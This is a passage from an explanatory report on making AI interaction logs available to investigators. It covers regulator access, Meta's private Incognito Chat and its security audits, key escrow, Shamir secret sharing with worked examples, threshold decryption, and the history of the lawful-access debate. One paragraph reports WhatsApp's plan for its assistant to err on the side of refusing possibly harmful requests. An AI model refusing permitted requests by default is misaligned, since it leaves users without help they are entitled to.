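Regulators have no role in CORDE. Users can read every declaration about their own data, and the AI company can read those addressed to it. Because the ledger signs the records, a regulator could verify any that a user chose to pass on, but the regulator could not request records or start an investigation itself. In the demonstration, the company wrote the investigating agent's prompt and received the agent's report, so the company could again define the problem narrowly.

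If the ledger accepted the bank supervisor as another authorised party, the supervisor could run the investigating agent itself and ask what had misled the payments agent, without relying on the bank or the AI company to frame the question. It could also act for people who have no contract with either firm. *Agentic Witnessing* describes a similar arrangement, in which an auditor's AI examines private material inside a TEE.

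CORDE declares every report to the user before delivering it, so a customer suspected of fraud would learn that the regulator was asking questions. Delaying the declaration would prevent this, but users could no longer rely on their records being complete. Lawmakers would have to decide when a delay was justified and how long it could last. The exception would at least be part of the measured code, where outside auditors could find it.

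The regulator could also help decide which software gets the key. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a system in which the user of a model and the owner of an add-on to that model each check the hardware and software against their own policy before releasing their secrets. If the AI company and the regulator both had to approve the investigating program, the company could not quietly replace it with one that overlooked the company's mistakes. But the regulator would have to review every update or risk holding up the service. That could be a lot of work, since Meta, for example, releases a new base system for its own TEEs every week. It seems more workable for the regulator to approve only the investigating program and the ledger's rules for releasing keys.

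Neither change would stop the company from switching the ledger off. To prevent that, the regulator or another independent body would have to run enough of the ledger's machines to keep it going.

### Meta's Incognito Chat

Meta already uses this kind of hardware in a consumer product. On 13 May 2026, it launched Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its AI assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that Meta cannot read the conversations and does not save them. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that closing the app or locking the phone ends a session and removes its context. The mode was still rolling out in August.

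Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes the underlying system. The user's phone first connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. The phone then checks the attestation and confirms that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has entered the software's digest in a log. To run a version that copied chats, Meta would have to get that version's digest into the log too, where researchers might notice it.

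Meta's staff cannot log in to the protected machines, and only approved types of system message can leave them. The service keeps no chat history, so the phone sends the earlier part of the conversation with each new request. Meta does receive readable text through one channel, the web searches of up to 100 characters that the model sends out when it needs current information. These searches do not have the user's identity attached, and users can see them and turn them off.

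Outside auditors found that the design was hard to implement. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. Among other faults, attestation reports lacked proof that they were fresh, and outsiders could not rebuild the software to check its measurement. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) reports that Meta fixed all eight high-severity issues before launch. A second auditor, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on WhatsApp's message-summary feature, which uses the same system, and confirmed from the source code that it kept no data between requests. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that TEEs "aren't a silver bullet", because any input that the measurement leaves out can become a weakness.

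If the system works as described, Meta cannot hand a conversation to the police, a court or a claimant. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) treats this as a real gain for users, whose chats are also much harder to steal. But Christakis points out that a company cannot step in to prevent harm if it cannot see the conversation. Meta also could not refer users to the police, as OpenAI does.

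Some moderation still happens inside the hardware. The model can refuse a request or direct a suicidal user to help, and separate safety programs can trigger a refusal. Christakis and Swire explain that Meta sees neither the request nor the refusal. In a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said the assistant would err on the side of refusing requests that might be harmful. Refusals may prevent some harm, but they would not alert anyone to a user who had already described a plan.

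Christakis and Swire also expect the design to reduce Meta's legal liability. Claimants in recent lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots argue that the company behind the chatbot knew, or should have known, about the danger. A company that closely monitors conversations collects evidence that claimants can use against it, while Meta will have almost no record of what its users discussed. Claimants could still argue that Meta should have designed the system better, so Christakis and Swire suggest examining how the company set its safety rules instead of what happened in a particular chat. This would reveal a badly designed filter, but not what the assistant told someone who later died. The computer security expert Alan Woodward told the BBC that he saw a risk of too little accountability for the AI's answers.

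Some of these losses result from a company's choices rather than from the hardware. Meta chose to keep no conversations, whereas CORDE saves them in a form that approved software can still examine. Meta also chose to receive no warnings from its safety programs, while OpenAI's Private Safety Processing passes on a category and severity. Meta's choices are probably the safest for someone asking about an illness, because a saved conversation could become evidence even if nobody could read it directly. They are much less suitable for an agent with access to a bank's payments.

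The best remaining evidence of a private chat may be on the user's phone. WhatsApp can generate a report on the phone showing what the user sent to the protected system, what the system sent back and which software handled the request. This feature is off by default, and its reports redact messages that are no longer available.

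## Escrowed keys and keys split among several holders

One party can usually make the log unreadable, whether the AI company, the customer or a set of protected machines controls the key. Key escrow guards against this by leaving a copy of the key with an outside escrow agent, who releases it under stated conditions. For the hypothetical bank, the agent could be a law firm that releases the key if the bank becomes insolvent, a court orders it or the bank supervisor demands it.

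The bank's second key, R, normally never leaves its key service, so it would be easier to escrow the data keys by encrypting a second copy of each with the escrow agent's public key. The agent could then decrypt every entry even if the bank's managers revoked R to hide a mistake, but an honest bank could no longer make its data permanently unreadable by revoking R.

Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer's *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* describes the main weaknesses of escrow, which has been controversial since the US government's Clipper chip in the 1990s. The escrow agent has to keep the key within easy reach of investigators while defending it against attackers who may have a government's resources. A thief who copies the key can decrypt with it and leave no trace, whereas misuse of a stolen signing key tends to produce forged certificates or signed malware that somebody may notice.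 The person who decides whether each legal demand is valid may also be careless or take bribes. An agent that served fifty banks would be a far more attractive target than any one of them.

### Splitting a key so that three of five must agree

The obvious remedy, cutting the key into pieces, makes it easier to guess for holders who pool their pieces. If five holders each had a fifth of a 256-bit key, any four of them would have only about 51 bits left to guess, which is within reach of a well-equipped attacker. If one holder lost a piece, the other four would have to guess it to open the log.

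Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, solves both problems. It works because three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. The key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the curve.

Suppose the key is 42. The software picks two random numbers, here 7 and 13, and calculates

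f(x) = 42 + 7x + 13x²

for x from 1 to 5. It works modulo 97, which means dividing each result by 97 and keeping only the remainder.

| Holder (x) | Result before taking the remainder | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 108 | 11 |
| 3 | 180 | 83 |
| 4 | 278 | 84 |
| 5 | 402 | 14 |

To recover the key, the holders combine their shares so that the random numbers cancel. Call the key s and the random numbers a and b. The first three shares are then s + a + b, s + 2a + 4b and s + 3a + 9b. Three times the first, minus three times the second, plus the third leaves exactly s:

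3·62 − 3·11 + 83 = 236, and 236 − 2·97 = 42

Other groups of three use different multipliers. Holders 3, 4 and 5 calculate 10·83 − 15·84 + 6·14 = −346, and adding 4·97 gives 42 again.

Holders 1 and 2 cannot work out the key by themselves. They know only that it equals 3·62 − 3·11 plus the third share, which is 56 plus the third share, modulo 97. If that share is 83, the key is 42, and if it is 84, the key is 43. Because the software chose a and b at random, all 97 values of the third share are equally likely, and each gives a different key. The two holders therefore know no more about the key than someone with no share, and a faster computer would not help them. The scheme needs remainders for this, because in ordinary arithmetic with positive numbers, holder 1 could tell from a share of 62 that the key was smaller than 62.

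For a real key, the software replaces 97 with a prime number larger than 2^256. The method is otherwise the same.

### Decrypting without assembling the key

Once three holders have recombined the key, the full key exists on some machine, and whoever runs that machine could keep a copy. The holders would then have to trust one party again. Threshold decryption avoids this because each holder applies their own share to the encrypted data, and the holders combine only the results.

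A common version uses powers of a public number g, in a number system where exponents wrap around at 97. The private key is still 42, and the public key is P = g^42. To lock a data key K, the logging software picks a random number r, scrambles K with P^r, stores c = g^r next to it, and erases r. Unscrambling K requires P^r, which is the same number as c^42. Three holders raise c to the power of their shares, giving c^62, c^11 and c^83. They then combine the results with the same multipliers as before:

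(c^62)^3 × (c^11)^−3 × c^83 = c^236 = c^42

This unlocks one data key. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to recover the shares or the private key from these powers, so the holders can reuse their shares. They can also generate the private key jointly, so that it never exists in one place.

When each conversation has its own data key, the holders can open the clerk's session without opening the bank agent's other sessions. If they assembled the private key instead, anyone who had it could read every session.

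Splitting the key protects the stored log only if the AI company erases the data key and its own readable copy of the session after the model has run.

### Leaks and losses in numbers

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, a 5% chance of being unavailable when an investigator calls, and no influence on the others. These percentages are only for illustration. The chance that attackers compromise at least three of five holders is

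10·0.05³·0.95² + 5·0.05⁴·0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. The same method gives the other figures.

| Arrangement | Chance of a leak | Chance that nobody can open the log |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders with a full copy each | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Five holders, all needed | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Five holders, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Three holders, all needed | 0.01% | 14% |
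| Three holders, any two needed | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Seven holders, any five needed | 0.0006% | 0.4% |

Compared with a single holder, a three-of-five split makes both a leak and a loss of access about forty times less likely. It can survive the theft of two shares and the loss of two others. Requiring all five holders makes a leak almost impossible, but the log would be inaccessible nearly a quarter of the time.

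### How cryptographers lost an election result

For its 2025 election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, split the key to the encrypted ballots among three members of its election committee. IACR (2025) explained that it required all three to take part in decryption so that no two could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. Two submitted their parts of the decryption, but nobody could count the votes because the third had irretrievably lost their private key, which IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

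IACR voided the election and started another in which any two of the three holders could decrypt the result. It also promised its trustees a clear written procedure. On the table's assumptions, the two-of-three rule cuts the chance of losing the result from 14% to 0.7% but raises the chance of a leak from 0.01% to 0.7%. If professional cryptographers can lose a key, so can a regulator or a court clerk. IACR could ask its members to vote again, but losing the key to the bank's log might make the only record of the incident unreadable.

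### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the answers. All these signatures ultimately depend on one root key. *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), published by ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, describes this key as the system's global trust anchor.

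IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows ICANN's staff to activate the hardware that holds the root zone key only with three of seven outside officers. These officers come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to the companies that operate the root. Each uses a smart card at a formal key ceremony. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, another person opens the equipment safe and a different person opens the credentials safe. All the cards have the same published PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from the safes, the outside officers and the witnesses.

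Another seven outsiders hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and any five can rebuild it. IANA requires written recovery plans for the permanent loss of two to four shares, and for the loss of more than four. Each holder must also prove every year that they still have their share. This yearly check seems the most useful part of the policy for anyone splitting the key to an AI log, because a holder who has lost a share may not notice for years. IACR discovered its loss only when it tried to count the votes.

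The root key is easier to manage than the key to an incident log because most of its uses are predictable. The policy requires the operator to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. If staff doubt that they can hold the next one, they can produce signatures in advance, an option IANA added to the policy in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Investigators have no similar option because they can't decrypt the log of an incident before it happens. Thirty days would also be too long to wait if they had to read a log quickly to stop an agent from repeating its mistake.

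### When several holders fail together

The percentages in the table assume that the holders fail independently. Suppose three of the five keep their shares with the same cloud firm, and there is a 1% chance of a break-in that exposes all three shares. The chance of a leak rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, even though the key is still split among five holders.

A court can have the same effect. If all five holders are in one country, a judge there can order three of them to decrypt. This helps an investigator with a good case, but it also means the split protects the log much more from thieves and rogue employees than from the state. Holders in several countries would be harder to compel, so an honest investigator would have to persuade more of them.

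The order may be forged. In *WarrInt*, Ukani, Greer and colleagues (2026) describe how Verizon received a fraudulent search warrant in 2023 and gave a woman's address to her stalker. Criminals have offered forged warrants and subpoenas online for $100 to $250. Recipients have difficulty verifying an order because the United States has more than 1.2 million sworn officers and no central register of them. Most warrants are also sealed, so the court won't confirm that they exist. Company staff typically spend only a few minutes reviewing each warrant.

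Many companies, including OpenAI, receive such demands through the same outside portal, Kodex. An impostor with a stolen police account could reach several key holders at once, and if they all accept the same convincing PDF, five reviews provide little more protection than one. WarrInt, a prototype that checks whether a warrant was forged or was altered after a judge signed it, identified every attempted forgery in the researchers' tests. It can't help if an officer gets a genuine warrant by lying to the judge.

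### Five possible holders for the bank's log

The key could plausibly be split among the AI company, the customer, a regulator, a court and a representative of the users. With a three-of-five split, any three can together decrypt the log, so it cannot be decrypted only if at least three refuse or are unavailable.

| Situation | Holders likely to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bank wants to hide its own mistake | AI company, supervisor, court, representative | The log opens |
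| The bank and the AI company both want to hide something | Supervisor, court, representative | The log opens, but only if all three act |
| The two firms want to read old sessions quietly | Bank, AI company | The log stays shut |
| The supervisor and the court want to browse without a specific incident | Supervisor, court | The log stays shut |
| An account holder sues, and the supervisor takes no interest | Court, representative | One of the two firms must agree, or the court must order it to |

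This is clearly better than leaving the key with either firm, because the two firms together can neither open the log nor stop others from opening it. But the public holders could often compel others to supply the shares they lack. A court that holds one share needs only two more, and it could order both firms to provide theirs.

The users' representative would be the hardest position to fill. The clerk who wrote the prompt is a user, but the people harmed are the account holders, and perhaps a supplier's employee who has no account. A public ombudsman could act for all of them if someone paid for its staff and security. If both firms resist, the log can be opened only if the ombudsman has kept its share of the key safe.

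Some people would want the court to approve every opening. The software can arrange this by splitting the key, 42, into two numbers that add up to it modulo 97, such as 60 and 79. The court gets 60, and the other four holders share 79 so that any two can recover it. Opening the log still takes three holders, but one must be the court. On the same 5% assumptions, the chance of a leak falls from 0.12% to 0.07%, while the chance that nobody can open the log rises from 0.12% to about 5%. The court's veto is therefore hard to justify on security grounds alone, though there may be good legal reasons to want it.

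Investigating a large incident would require many decryptions. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked through about 1,300 transcripts. In an abstract that IACR listed in November 2025, Agarwal, Babel and colleagues improve a method that lets a committee decrypt a chosen batch of messages from a larger pool while the rest stay private. For a batch of 512, their version needs about a sixth as much computation as before. They designed it for blockchains, but an investigator who needs several hundred sessions out of millions has much the same problem.

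The AI company could also guard against deletion by giving copies of the encrypted log to several of the holders, who could not read any of it without enough key shares.

### Warrants that leave a public trace

Three dishonest holders could open a log without telling anyone. Cryptographers who study police surveillance have looked for ways to make such access leave a record.

*Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a protocol that Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh developed for cases such as requests for phone records. The investigator cannot read a record until the court that approved the request publishes a sealed version of its order. Only the court and the investigator can see which record the order covers. If someone later challenges the order, the court can unseal it but cannot substitute a different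 one. In tests, an advanced version of the protocol was reasonably fast even with data on a national scale.

The company that stores the data does not have to learn at the time which record the investigator opened. This would be useful for AI logs when the company is a suspect, because it would not know which session to explain away. CORDE, by contrast, would have told the user about each report.

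Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, objected in a comment on the post that making agencies obey courts is not enough, because once the state calls a whistleblower a criminal, it has grounds for a warrant. The same would apply to a bank employee who had asked an AI system how to report the bank.

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, try to show the public that secret surveillance follows the rules. They were responding to concerns raised by a US magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, who had noticed that courts often forget to unseal orders after the need for secrecy has passed. Their system uses commitments, which, like a deposited digest with a random number added, hide a document but stop anyone from swapping it later. The procedure has three steps:

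1. The judge issues a secret order and posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, with the date when the secrecy ends.
2. The police send their request to the company. They post a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order. Such a proof convinces readers that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
3. The company hands over the data and posts a commitment to what it sent, with a proof that it stayed within the order.

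Each proof is 287 bytes, and anyone can check the simpler ones in a few milliseconds. If linking a request to one order would reveal too much, the police can prove that it matches one of up to 1,000 orders. Producing that proof can take a couple of minutes, and checking it takes about a third of a second.

The system would have hindered a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. The forged orders would not have matched any judge's commitment on the ledger.

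Frankle and colleagues also use secret sharing to publish statistics. Each judge splits a figure, such as the number of orders issued against Google, into twelve shares, one for each regional appeals court. The appeals courts calculate the national total without seeing any judge's figure. Attackers would have to compromise all twelve courts to learn one. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. Regulators could use the same method to count how often anyone opened an AI log.

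If the police and the company collude, they can still post nothing to the ledger, or post a false but consistent record. Frankle and colleagues rely on judges to check the ledger when the data appears as evidence in court. Judges would therefore catch little in an incident investigation that never reached court.

Green and colleagues pursue a harder goal, a system in which nobody, including police and judges acting together, can decrypt anything without leaving public evidence. They found this possible for messages sent after the police activate a warrant. The police publish some information about the warrant, and the sender's software then attaches a second encrypted copy to each message, which the police can open only if the warrant covers that message.

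Incident investigators nearly always need past messages. When the AI company encrypted the clerk's request, nobody knew it would matter, so no warrant existed. An ordinary system would keep a key that could open everything, which Green and colleagues want to avoid. They propose instead to encrypt each message so that it opens with proof that a valid warrant is on the public ledger, and no one holds a key. This requires extractable witness encryption, and a version general enough to work for any kind of proof probably cannot exist. They also prove that any system meeting their standard for past messages would itself provide a form of this encryption, so a simpler design is unlikely to avoid the difficulty.

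Green and colleagues do not propose their designs for real use, and they suggest that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse. A three-of-five split avoids the mathematical difficulty but gives weaker protection, since three colluding holders could still decrypt in secret. Green and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether split keys, secure hardware and legal rules give enough protection. These measures might be enough for the bank's log. The alternatives already in use leave the key with one firm, and five holders who watch one another are harder to corrupt than one.

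*Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* aims to provide a related reassurance. In its basic scheme, the escrow authority chooses in advance whose messages it will be able to open, and it can later prove to anyone it did not choose that it could not have opened theirs. The paper then extends the idea to past messages and escrowed keys.

### No known use with AI logs

No AI company appears to have put the keys to its interaction logs in escrow or split them among independent holders, although a private contract could require either without outsiders knowing. Customer-managed keys leave control with the customer alone, and even CORDE leaves control with a single ledger service.

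Key splitting is well established. Shamir's method is more than forty years old, and the root key's custodians have made a similar arrangement work. A bank, its AI company and its supervisor could agree on a two-of-three split in their next contract. The two firms could still open the log together without the supervisor, but neither firm alone could lock the supervisor out. However, the firms would have to pay for an arrangement whose main effect would be to make evidence against them easier to obtain.

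## The dispute over government access to encrypted data

In April 1993 the US government proposed to hold the keys to encrypted telephone calls, with each key split between two federal agencies. The plan, known as the Clipper chip, set off a public dispute over lawful access, the ability of authorities to read encrypted data with legal authorisation. Most of the arguments for and against keeping a spare key for investigators come from this dispute, although they mainly concern phones and messages rather than logs.

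### How Clipper's two key holders worked

The Clipper chip was hardware that manufacturers could build into telephones. It used a strong encryption method designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and each chip had its own permanent key. Denning and Smid describe the escrow system in *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the programme, and Denning was one of the outside experts who reviewed the classified technology.

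When a computer programmed a chip, it split the chip's key into two components. One went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury Department. Officers from both agencies had to attend the programming. At first they kept the components, in encrypted form, on floppy disks in safes. If police with a wiretap order came across an encrypted call, they were to follow this procedure:

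1. A special decryption device reads the chip's serial number from data that the phone sends with the call.
2. The police give both agencies the number and certify their legal authority. A government attorney confirms that the wiretap is authorised.
3. Officers from each agency bring their component on a disk and load it into the device.
4. The device combines the components, recovers the chip's key and decrypts the calls.
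5. The police erase the key by the end of the authorised period and send both agencies confirmation.

Nobody needed to see a key, and the officers who held the components could not use the decryption device. But a chip's key decrypted every call made with that chip, so police who failed to erase it could have decrypted calls made outside the period the order covered. Both holders also belonged to the executive branch, as the FBI does, so splitting the key between them protected people better from a corrupt official than from a dishonest administration.

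### Why the government gave up

The public disliked the plan from the start. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that NIST received 320 comments on it, two of them favourable, and that a poll in March 1994 found 80% of Americans opposed. Many critics did not trust the government to hold the keys. Companies worried about the cost and feared that a voluntary standard would become compulsory. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which US agents held the keys when they could buy others.

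In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep Clipper's strong encryption while blocking the government's access. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) writes that Clipper would probably have failed anyway, because software could by then encrypt calls at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required special hardware. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with Clipper, a telephone attachment that cost more than $1,000.

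The government tried again in 1996, this time with private firms holding the keys. It offered to let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build key recovery into later products. This attempt also failed. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people from the period for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* and concluded that the decisive factor was the technology industry's argument that foreigners would not buy products with escrowed keys. The European Commission rejected key escrow in 1997, and by late 1999 the US government had lifted almost all its export limits on retail encryption products.

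Not all the interviewees agreed. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave more weight to court rulings against the export rules and to public anger over privacy. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel when Clipper began, said nobody had looked closely at the industry's claim. He suggested the keys for products sold in Turkey could have been held there, under Turkish court orders.

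Clipper's failure is weak evidence about whether two holders can keep a key safe, because the arrangement barely operated. Denning and Smid wrote in September 1994 that neither agency had yet released a working key component to the police. Clipper's failure is better evidence that customers will avoid a key holder they distrust, which matters to an AI company with customers in many countries.

### The security case against escrow

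While the government was still pressing for key recovery, a group of cryptographers and security researchers set out the technical objections. Their report first appeared in 1997, and Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, reissued it with a new preface. They did not object to every spare key. A business that encrypts its archives has good reason to keep one, perhaps in a bank's safe deposit box. The trouble came from what governments wanted in addition:

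- Access had to be secret. This removes the key's owner as a check on misuse, since the owner is the person most likely to notice and complain.
- Every product had to include it. Escrow agents would have to verify requests from more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone.
- Access had to be fast. US rules called for an answer within two hours, day or night, which leaves little time to question a doubtful order and rules out the safe deposit box.

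Abelson and colleagues accepted that splitting keys reduces some of the risk. But splitting them costs more, and under a tight deadline the system that reassembles the pieces becomes a weak point.

Most of the group reunited after FBI director James Comey and the British prime minister, David Cameron, revived the demand for access. In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued that the damage would now be greater because so much more depended on encryption. Many services had adopted forward secrecy, which means using a fresh key for each exchange and deleting it afterwards, so that someone who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Escrow has to preserve a way to read old messages, so letting police look back a year puts everyone's data from that year at risk.

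Another objection was that building in government access would make systems more complex. Each new feature can interact with others in ways that create security holes, and a feature meant for secret use is hard to test openly. The NSA examined telephone switches built to meet government wiretapping requirements and found security problems in every one submitted. Escrow would also concentrate keys in a few places that would be worth a great deal of effort to attack.

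In Greece, someone turned on the wiretapping function in Vodafone Greece's telephone switches and listened to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months. The company had not bought the function or the auditing tools that went with it, but an upgrade in 2003 installed the function anyway. Vodafone Greece discovered the wiretapping only when some text messages went astray, and nobody has identified the culprits. In Italy, insiders at the national telephone company appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people over a decade.

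A larger case became public in the United States in October 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to China had reached the systems that American telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the next month that the hackers had copied information covered by such orders. These cases show that spies target access built for the police, and that the company running it may not notice. Because they involved wiretap systems rather than escrowed keys, they cannot be used to estimate how often an escrow agent would lose a key.

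Abelson and colleagues thought that legal jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle, because if one government gets access, others will ask for it, and somebody must decide which of them respect the rule of law enough to qualify. Britain's dispute with Apple supports part of this argument. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to cloud backups that only users could decrypt, according to the Washington Post. Apple responded by withdrawing that form of encryption from new users in Britain, which left them with less protection against thieves as well as the police. The US director of national intelligence said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but the Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order limited to British users.

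### The case for lawful access

Comey said he wanted a "front door" rather than a back door, meaning that companies would design their products to allow access under court orders and clear law. Otherwise, he argued, companies would have to improvise when the police arrived, and good encryption might leave them unable to help.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined both sides in *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018). The report says law enforcement officials pointed to the growing importance of digital evidence, the limits of other sources, and the spread of default encryption. Default encryption now protects criminals even if they do not choose to use it. Courts and police had long been able to get communications from the companies that carried them, but the report points out that they cannot do this when the companies do not hold the keys. A manufacturer's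 design decision can then keep investigators from getting evidence even when a judge has found good reason for a search.

The committee did not recommend for or against access. It concluded that an access mechanism always weakens security to some degree, and that lacking one always hampers investigations to some degree. The size of each effect depends on the details of the mechanism and on the crimes involved. This conclusion is more useful for AI logs than a general verdict on escrow, because it allows for an arrangement that weakens security only slightly and helps with serious incidents.

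The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) was written by a working group that included a former FBI general counsel, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Ronald Rivest and Susan Landau, who had both co-written *Keys under doormats*. The group agreed that developers can build encryption with access for a third party, since some companies' IT departments already recover data from employees' encrypted disks. Its members could not agree on whether the law should require such access.

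The group did agree that no single rule would suit data in the cloud, data in transit and data on devices. It concentrated on phones in police custody, where it found more common ground than on encrypted communications. A seized phone is one device with a fixed set of data, whereas a means of access to a messaging service could expose everyone's future conversations. In its June 2025 roadmap on lawful access to data, the European Commission promised further technical work on encryption.

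Neither side has good figures on how often encryption defeats an investigation. Blaze cites the official US wiretap report for 2010, which counted 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in six and recovered the evidence in all six. That probably understates the problem, because police have little reason to seek a wiretap they expect to be useless, and the count leaves out locked devices. But New America's *Separating the Fact from Fiction* (2019), a brief from an organisation that campaigns for strong encryption, notes that the FBI admitted in 2018 to overstating how many phones it could not open.

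### Microsoft's spare keys

Governments already get access to encrypted data when a company keeps a copy of the key. Early in 2025 the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant for the recovery keys to three laptops, in an investigation of fraud in Guam's Covid unemployment programme. The laptops used BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, which many Windows computers turn on automatically. Microsoft supplied the keys, which unlocked the laptops. These details come from QOSHE's *Microsoft Gave FBI Keys To Unlock Encrypted Data, Exposing Major Privacy Flaw* (2026), a copy of the Forbes report that revealed the case. Neowin's *FBI bypasses "impenetrable" encryption using BitLocker keys supplied by Microsoft* reports that Microsoft receives about 20 requests for such keys a year.

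The FBI probably needed Microsoft's keys to read the encrypted data. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* quotes a 2025 court document in which a forensic expert at another federal agency admitted that the agency had no tools for breaking into BitLocker devices. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union told Forbes that storing keys remotely "can be quite dangerous", especially once governments with poor human rights records start asking for them.

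Twenty requests a year is far from mass surveillance. Microsoft also had only the keys, not the laptops, so a thief who stole all of its keys would still have to get hold of each computer. An AI company that stores both its logs and their keys lacks this safeguard.

### Which objections apply to AI logs

An ordinary AI company handles every prompt in readable form and often keeps a log, whereas a telephone company can carry a call without understanding it. The objections to escrow therefore apply differently to an ordinary AI service than to one whose operator cannot read the chats.

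| Objection to escrow | Log the AI company can already read | Chats the AI company cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Access requires a complex new mechanism | Mostly no, since staff can retrieve and decrypt a session | Yes, someone has to build a way in |
| One store becomes a target | Yes, even without a rule on access | Yes, once the company starts saving chats |
| Old data stays readable | Yes, if a rule makes the company keep it for longer | Yes, where previously nothing survived |
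| Many governments will want access | Yes, and they can already demand it | Yes, and the company can no longer answer that it has nothing |
| Criminals will go elsewhere | Yes for deliberate misuse, but hardly for accidents at banks | Yes |

The Clipper chip would have let government agencies listen to calls that otherwise only the callers could hear. Splitting the key to an AI company's existing log would instead restrict access, because the company, which can now read the log alone, would need others to agree. The extra software could still contain mistakes, but the company can already read the whole log. This argument does not cover customers with zero data retention. A law requiring the company to keep their conversations would create a new store of data, and those customers would be more exposed than they are now, even if the key were well split.

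It also does not justify giving investigators a direct connection to the log. In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson and colleagues extend their warning to systems that hold readable data, such as social networks to which police want fast, automated access. They cite Chinese agents who broke into Google's systems and examined its database of surveillance targets. Attackers have much less of an opening when a supervisor asks for one session and waits for someone to retrieve it.

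Most incident investigators could also do without secret access, fast access and universal coverage, the three demands that worried the researchers in the 1990s. After the misdirected email, the hypothetical bank already knows that something went wrong, so the supervisor doesn't need to read the log in secret. Waiting a day for several key holders to respond would usually be acceptable. A rule could cover agents that make payments for banks without covering every chatbot. Some cases would still call for secrecy or speed, such as a fraud run by the customer or an attack in progress, but the rules for other incidents need not meet those demands.

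What remains looks more like the spare keys that businesses already keep. In an example from *Keys under doormats*, a fraud investigator who wants to read a rogue trader's laptop in London can have a police officer serve a decryption notice on the bank's chief executive. Abelson and colleagues think such arrangements work tolerably well in a regulated industry within one country but do not scale to the whole internet. The bank's payments agent operates in that kind of setting, unlike a consumer chatbot with users worldwide.

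The London example also has weaknesses that apply to AI logs. The suspect may have lost the key or pretend to have lost it, and the escrow agent may be abroad or an opponent in a lawsuit. An AI company that holds the key to a log of its own model's mistakes is quite likely to be that opponent. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) explains that ordinary commercial escrow reduces this problem by using an agent with legally defined duties, under terms that all the parties can see. Clipper's users had no such contract with NIST or the Treasury.

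Keeping many people's conversations in one store is dangerous whoever holds the keys. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* points out that one saved chat can end up in a police referral, a government demand, a lawsuit or a data breach. The memory and tools that make an assistant useful add to the danger, because memory turns separate conversations into a long-term profile and tools record what the user did as well as what they said.

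Abelson and colleagues noted in the 1990s that investigators have to go back to the escrow agent more often if each session has its own key. That would seriously burden police monitoring a suspect's daily calls, but it would barely affect a supervisor who needs the clerk's session and perhaps a few others.

A spare key also lets its holder, or anyone who steals it, write false entries into the log. Hashes of the log deposited beforehand with a separate party would expose those entries.

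### Chats the AI company cannot read

The old objections to government access apply almost unchanged to services such as Meta's Incognito Chat. To help investigators, Meta would have to start saving the chats and create a key usable outside the protected hardware. Someone new could then potentially read any user's chats. A government order might also lead Meta to withdraw the private mode from that country, as Apple did with its encrypted backups in Britain.

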